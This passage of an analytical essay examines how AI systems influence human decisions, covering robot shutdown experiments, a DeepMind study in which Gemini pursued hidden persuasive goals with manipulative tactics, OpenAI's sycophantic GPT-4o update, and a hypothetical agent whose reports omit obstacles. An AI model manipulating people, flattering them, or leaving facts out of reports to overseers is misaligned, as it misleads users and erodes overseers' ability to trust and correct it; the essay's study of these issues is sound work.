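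A machine can also affect people without saying anything. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robot arm that had leaned towards them, as if interested, while they sorted screws. When the motors all cut out at once and the arm collapsed, most students described it as having died. When it folded itself up slowly first, most said that it had gone to sleep. The researchers designed the slow movement, but the collapse is what normally happens when an arm loses power, so it is closer to unintended influence than any of the pleas. However, it happens after the person has pressed the button, so it could only affect a later decision, which the experiment did not include.

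### Models with a goal in the prompt

Unlike the robots, which could only repeat their lines, a language model composes its own. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies of the effect on a much larger group of people. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, gave their views on a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some then discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while others turned over cards that argued for one side. Everyone then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

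In all of these conversations, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal of winning the person over to a particular side. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, while in the other they instead told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

Like El-Sayed and colleagues, the researchers separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome, and they count manipulation as harm in the process even when it fails. They measured the process by having an AI judge check the model's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. For the outcome, they counted changes in belief and action.

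The researchers define manipulation as "deliberately" undermining someone's reasoning, but both of their measures identify it by its function, and neither tests for intent. The judge classifies sentences, and the only evidence of an aim is the one the researchers wrote into the prompt.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one of the tactics when the prompt asked for them, compared with 8.8% when it only set the goal. The extra tactics had little effect on people's views. The table gives the share of participants who changed sides, counting only those who started out opposed to the side the model or the cards argued for.

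| Topic | Model told to use tactics | Model given only the goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The gap between the two versions of the model was statistically significant only in health. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds. These appeals may have backfired, or the model may have used them when somebody was already resisting.

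People's actions changed less than their opinions. About 40% signed the policy petition after talking to either version of the model, compared with 34% after reading the cards, and the share who gave money did not differ significantly. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every comparison. A company shouldn't assume that its own overseers would respond like any of these groups, or like the students in the robot experiments.

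The study offers little direct evidence on influence without an aim, because the model always had one when it talked to real people. The researchers also generated policy conversations in which another language model played the participant, and in some of these they asked Gemini only to help the person reach a decision. The tactics then appeared in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% when Gemini had a persuasive goal and 64.5% when the prompt also asked for tactics. But leaving out a known fact isn't one of the eight tactics, so a judge looking for them would find nothing wrong with the incomplete Friday report.

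The cards resemble that report more closely than the conversations do. They had no aim of their own, couldn't adapt to the reader, and presented only one side. Between 31% and 46% of the people who started out opposed changed sides after reading them. On health, among people who were neutral or already agreed, the cards strengthened the views of 58%, compared with 50% for the model with only a goal. This suggests that selective presentation alone can change people's views a good deal. But the study had no group that read nothing or read both sides, so some of these people might have changed their answers anyway. As with the robot's plea, people had also chosen the cards for their effect.

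The study also could not show the significant harm that the EU's ban requires, because no ethical experiment could cause it. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants could lose at most a small bonus.

Telling people what a model is doing can protect them, at least when it uses tactics that can be labelled. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled the model's tactics and named the incentive behind them. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the labels. Such labels would probably give less help to an overseer reading the Friday report. The report contains no flattery or pressure to label, and the agent has no hidden incentive to stay running, but the report leaves out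 the fact about the billing addresses that the overseer needs.

### An update that users liked too much

Companies also change how their models talk to people without instructing the models to persuade. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, none of which the company had intended.

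The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift towards flattery larger. The ratings created a training incentive to please people, whatever the finished model was aiming at.

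This is the company's early assessment, not an experimental result. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it doesn't report retraining the model with only the ratings removed. The experiments by Williams and colleagues, which used simulated ratings as the reward, supply some of the missing evidence. The effect was in the same direction in both cases. The laboratory study is better evidence of its cause, while OpenAI's experience shows that a large company's checks can miss it.

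User approval also affected the decision to release the model. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was trying to get itself released by giving answers that pleased people. The release is a real example of incidental influence on a decision about whether to run a system, although the decision was about starting the system, not stopping it.

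The influence did not last long. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, had decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since promised to hold back a model when testers have serious doubts about its behaviour, even if users rate it well. This gives decision-makers evidence that doesn't depend on whether the model's answers please users.

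OpenAI lists emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its concerns, but doesn't say how many people were harmed. Its account is much more informative about how the update came to be released than about its effects on people.

### The model that users wanted back

A little over three months later, OpenAI made a decision about GPT-4o that looked more like a shutdown. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models that people could choose in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying that they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o after all, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

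The model's manner may explain the August reversal. OpenAI had used people's ratings to shape how its models behaved, and many people found the resulting model warm. Some grew attached to it and campaigned to keep it when the company tried to withdraw it. On this reading, people defended a model that had no stake in its own survival because its training had favoured answers that people liked.

The other reading is that users were defending something they had good reason to value. They had built working habits and writing projects around GPT-4o, and they lost access to it with almost no warning. Regulars may object when a café closes, but that doesn't mean the café manipulated them. A company that reverses a decision after thousands of subscribers complain has responded to relevant information about what its customers want.

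The protests fit both readings, and both could be true, since a pleasant manner can cause an attachment that people would still endorse after learning how the manner came about. Researchers could apply Tarsney's test of what people would choose with the relevant information and time to think. They could explain to attached users how ratings had shaped GPT-4o, let them use GPT-4o and its replacement for a few weeks, and see which they preferred. If most still wanted GPT-4o, it would be hard to argue that its manner had misled them.

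There are other reasons not to treat the episode as an experiment on the model's manner. Users lost the old model and gained an unfamiliar one on the same day, so some may have been complaining about GPT-5. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, so the version they lost was a different one. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep paying customers happy, whatever it thought of their attachment.

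Neither reading requires GPT-4o to have aimed at anything. In this respect the case best matches the robot experiments, in which people also tried to keep a machine running without the machine having any aim. But the students controlled the switch themselves, whereas the users who protested had to persuade OpenAI, and six months later, when few people still used the model, their lobbying wasn't enough. Giving an agent an indifferent objective doesn't stop its users from lobbying its overseer.

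### Obstacles that go unmentioned

The Friday report leaves out a fact but contains no plea or attempt to charm. Suppose a company updates its coding agent, and the new version takes fewer improper actions than the old one but more often fails to mention an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file.

An overseer who judged the new version by the rate of improper actions would see an improvement but would have less reason to trust its account of a failed task.

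If the company then told the agent to report every obstacle and it omitted fewer, overseers would benefit, but they still wouldn't know why it had left obstacles out before. The instruction could have overcome a habit of writing tidy summaries, or it could equally have worked on a model that was seeking its user's approval and had now learned that the user approved of candour.

The seriousness of such an omission also depends on the reader. A programmer who runs the code will soon find that a file is missing, and may lose only a few minutes. An overseer who has only the report could approve another week of work, believing the file was there.
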